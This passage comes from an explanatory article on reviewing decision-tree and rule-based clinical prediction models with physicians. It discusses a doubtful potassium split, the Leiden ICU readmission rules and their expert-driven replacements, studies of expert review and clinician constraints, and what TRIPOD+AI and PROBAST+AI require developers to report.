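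Researchers who investigate the split as a possible discovery should start with the easier checks. Red blood cells that burst in a badly handled sample release potassium and raise the reading, so some of the high values may be laboratory errors. The hospital can also look at whether staff gave potassium or drugs that affect it, whether creatinine explains the difference, and whether risk rises steadily with potassium or only jumps at 4.4. If the pattern remains after these checks, the researchers can write down what they expect and test it on new patients.

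Investigating an unexplained split can be useful even when it leads to no discovery. Gennatas and colleagues traced puzzling rules to breathing tubes, which their original data did not record. They then found that the other variables predicted with 97 per cent accuracy whether a patient had one. Clinicians will probably learn nothing useful from most odd last splits, though, and investigating each one takes their time.

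### Giving no prediction

One option is to give no prediction for patients in the doubtful leaf. In the example this affects 3 per cent of patients, but it ignores the information from their urea and blood pressure. It is more useful to give them the risk of the group above, which is 40 per cent with an interval of 26 to 55. Giving no prediction makes more sense when the group above is also too small to guide the decision.

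### The Leiden pilot

The clearest example of physicians' objections changing a learned model comes from Leiden University Medical Center. Yang (2024), in *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning*, used records from the hospital's intensive-care unit to predict which patients would return within seven days of leaving it. About 7 per cent did. Yang trained the model on 9,737 patients, with 550 variables each, and tested it on another 2,435.

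The model is a set of rules with no order. In a tree, changing an upper split changes which patients reach everything below it. In Yang's model each rule stands more or less by itself, so a physician can reject one and leave the others alone. The program produced five:

| Conditions | Risk of return | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Highest urea at least 12.1, and median breathing rate in the last 24 hours at least 23.5 | 22.3% | 494 |
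| Longest clotting time at least 43.1, and mean urea at least 16.3 | 19.9% | 548 |
| Mean white-cell count in the last 24 hours at least 20.8 | 16.2% | 464 |
| At least 6 potassium measurements in the first 24 hours, and specialty not "ICCTC" | 13.1% | 1,979 |
| At least 2 platelet measurements in the first 24 hours, last urea below 9.2, and specialty "ICCTC" | 1.9% | 3,922 |
| None of these | 5.9% | 3,220 |

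("ICCTC" probably stands for cardiothoracic surgery. Some patients fit more than one rule.)

The five-rule model had an AUC of 0.705 in the test patients, compared with 0.690 for a CART tree with 25 leaves. The model's stated risks differed from the observed risks in those patients by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the tree. We would expect a difference as small as the model's when each risk comes from hundreds of patients.

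One expert from the hospital read the rules and objected to two of them. For each objection, Yang removed the rule from the original set, banned the variable in question, and had the program search for the best replacement:

| | Original rule | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Objection to the number of platelet measurements | At least 2 platelet measurements, with low urea and specialty "ICCTC": 1.9% risk, 3,922 patients | At least 2 white-cell measurements, with the same other conditions: 1.9% risk, 3,958 patients |
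| Objection to the white-cell rule, which has only one condition | Mean white-cell count at least 20.8: 16.2% risk, 464 patients | No C-reactive protein value in the last 24 hours: 3.0% risk, 839 patients |

The AUC rose to 0.706 after the first change and fell to 0.704 after the second. A measure that gives more weight to the rare readmissions stayed at 0.164 after the first and rose to 0.172 after the second. Yang concludes that the program can incorporate physicians' objections without predicting any worse, which is true of these two changes.

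It is much less clear that the rules became more medical. Laboratories usually count platelets and white cells in the same blood sample, so the first replacement selects nearly the same patients for nearly the same reason, that staff took blood at least twice. The expert had objected to one variable, and the program replaced it with the most similar one. Banning every variable that counts measurements would have been better, but it would also have removed the rule about six potassium measurements, which the expert did not object to.

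The second replacement looks worse than the original. A white-cell count above 20 is nearly twice the normal upper limit and often means a serious infection, so it is a sensible reason to expect a patient to return. The new rule relies on staff not having measured C-reactive protein, probably because the patient seemed well. It would stop working if the hospital began to measure the protein in everyone.

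The original rule flagged patients at high risk, but its replacement picks out patients at low risk. The original covered about 75 of the roughly 680 readmissions in the training data. Some of those patients would still fit another high-risk rule, but the others would no longer be flagged. The AUC barely changed, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

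Yang does not report asking the expert to review the replacement rules, and did not measure trust. A hospital that edits a model this way should show the new rule to the person who rejected the old one, and list the patients whose predicted risk has changed.

### Experts in place of test patients

When data are very scarce, researchers may be tempted to have experts check a tree instead of testing it on a separate group of patients. Kokol, Zorman and colleagues (1998), in *The Limitations of Decision Trees and Automatic Learning*, tried this in Maribor, Slovenia. They had 24 measurements on 82 children who had undergone surgery, and wanted to predict which children tend to develop metabolic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood. Only ten did. The researchers asked medical experts to check the trees branch by branch and set no children aside for testing. They argued that an expert can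 read every branch, while the patients in a test group would hardly ever cover them all.

The experts found explanations for most of the splits. For example, children with few red cells get less oxygen to their tissues, which produces acid. But they found no logical explanation for a split on the change in platelet count. The study had only ten affected children, and this split was the sixth question on its path, so it can only have come from a few cases.

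The explanations the experts did find are more worrying. The experts attributed one split to the stress of surgery and fasting in children with relatively low body weight. But that part of the tree predicted acidosis in children aged four to six who weighed between 20.5 and 31 kg, and not in the lighter ones. Unless the experts meant low weight compared with older children, they explained the split backwards.

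Another split used the length of the operation. It predicted acidosis after operations of under 59 minutes and no acidosis after those of 59 to 102 minutes. Between 102 and 146 minutes the prediction depended on age, and after that it was no acidosis again. The experts took this as evidence that the causes are complex, but chance produces the same kind of alternation in small groups.

Kokol and colleagues concluded that overfitting (learning chance patterns in the data) had done less harm than they had feared, but an expert's approval can't show that. An expert who reviews a branch can find contradictions, impossible combinations and variables that no one would have at the bedside, but an estimate of how often the branch is right in new patients is still needed.

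Such reviews work better when the reviewers have a written standard to compare with. Lamy, Ellini and colleagues (2008), in *Use of the C4.5 machine learning algorithm*, tested software that advises on drugs for type 2 diabetes. They ran it on 147,680 combinations of inputs, summarised its answers as a 60-node tree, and asked two physicians to compare the tree with the French guideline. When the researchers deliberately deleted some of the software's rules, the physicians found the resulting errors. But the physicians were checking the software against a guideline, and no guideline covers a potassium of 4.4 in this group of patients.

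### Constraining, editing and choosing trees with clinicians

Researchers have recently found that clinicians' input usually improves accuracy only slightly, and mainly when there are few patients to learn from or when the model is used on a new group of patients.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, asked five clinicians which variables should always raise or always lower the chance of surviving ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. They settled on nine of the 23 variables and required a model made of many trees to respect those directions. The constrained model predicted better than the unconstrained one when trained on 100 or 200 patients, and the two were equally accurate when trained on more. But an unconstrained model trained on 68,345 patients still predicted that survival would go up and down as the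 cancer stage increased, so a large dataset doesn't remove every odd pattern.

The potassium question has only 40 patients, well within the range where constraints might help, but nobody knows which direction to require for potassium in these patients.

In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (2025), Digitale, Franzon and colleagues applied the method of Gennatas and colleagues to children on ventilators. They had 25 clinicians judge 46 learned rules for predicting when staff could successfully remove a child's breathing tube, and then dropped the rules on which clinicians and data disagreed most:

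| Rules dropped | AUC, same unit | AUC, another unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| 3 | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 7 | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| 11 | 0.808 | 0.796 |

Dropping three rules produced a small but statistically significant improvement in the other unit. Dropping seven or more made predictions significantly worse in the original unit. Digitale and colleagues consider the differences too small to matter clinically, and they didn't have another group of patients to use for choosing the best number of rules to drop.

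In the training data, none of the cases that fitted the most disputed rule ended in a successful removal, though clinicians expected these patients to have a better than average chance. Among new patients who fitted the rule, the share of successful removals was 0.2 in one unit and 0.4 in the other, so the original figure of zero did not hold up. The clinicians' objection was a useful warning, although Digitale and colleagues think the rule's description of time on the ventilator may have confused them.

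Gennatas and colleagues had reported a more practical benefit in adults. When their model used only rules that clinicians largely agreed with, it reached its best accuracy with about 400 training patients instead of 800. They saw this benefit when they tested the model on a revised version of the database, but not when they trained and tested it on the same version.

Letting clinicians name the variables they want seems less effective. In *Human-guided Rule List Learning for Length of Stay Classification*, Mor-Puigventós (2023) steered a program towards clinicians' preferred variables to predict how long patients at a Barcelona children's hospital would stay after heart surgery. The clinicians found the rules understandable but not medically relevant.

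Other programs let users make more direct changes. In tests of *GuideR* (2018) on survival data, user-guided rules differed greatly from automatic ones, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. *Talking Back* (2025) proposes ways to force a user's chosen feature into a decision tree, such as giving it extra weight when the program chooses splits, or inserting it afterwards and rebuilding the branches around it. Either way, the added split divides the patients further, so the leaves below it may contain even fewer.

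Choosing from a list of good trees avoids some of this rebuilding. Babbar and colleagues point out that exchanges between experts and developers are slow when a program returns one model at a time. Their program lists near-optimal trees in which risk falls along each path. On a heart-disease dataset, these trees made more errors than ordinary near-optimal trees (22.3 against 20.3 per cent) but missed fewer of the people with the disease (19.8 against 23.7 per cent). We know of no study that measured whether trees clinicians chose from such a list did better in new patients.

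### What developers have to report

The current reporting guideline for prediction models is the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a checklist of 27 items. Among other things, it asks developers to report:

- how they chose the sample size and handled missing data
- how they built, tuned and tested the model
- how many patients and outcomes each analysis included
- the full model, so that others can use and test it
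- its performance with confidence intervals, including in important subgroups

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging a model rather than a list of what to report, but developers need to supply the information assessors need to use it. It has 16 questions about how they developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering patients, predictors, outcome and analysis. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied it, assessors check whether each predictor is available when the model is meant to be used. They also look for too few patients, poor handling of missing data, overfitting, and leakage, where information from the test patients or the outcome gets into the model.

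An assessor would probably question the size of the invented study, which has 80 deaths and 20 candidate measurements, or four deaths per measurement. The *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* called a ratio of 1.3 "critically low" in the tree study with 21 infections. But as far as we know, neither standard specifically requires developers to report the number of patients in each leaf, so a developer could follow both and still print "25 per cent" without showing that it comes from 3 of 12 patients.

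### A review sheet for each split

Developers and physicians can fill in this sheet together before a hospital uses a tree. The answers here are for the potassium split.

| Question | Potassium above 4.4 |
|---|---|
| How many patients and deaths are on each side? | 13 deaths in 28, and 3 in 12 |
| What is the interval for the smaller side? | 9% to 53% |
| How many candidates did the program compare? | Up to 780 |
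| Which decisions change if we remove the split? | Those with a treatment threshold between 25% and 46% |
| Does it come back in resampled trees, or does another variable replace it? | Not yet checked |
| Could it reflect what staff did, a missing value or a measurement error? | Possibly: treatment, or burst cells in the sample |
| Did anyone predict its direction before seeing the outcomes? | No |
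| Has anyone tested this split separately in other patients? | No |
| What do we do now? | Remove it and print "40%, 16 of 40 died" |
| What would change our minds? | A gap of more than about 11 points in several hundred new patients from the same subgroup |
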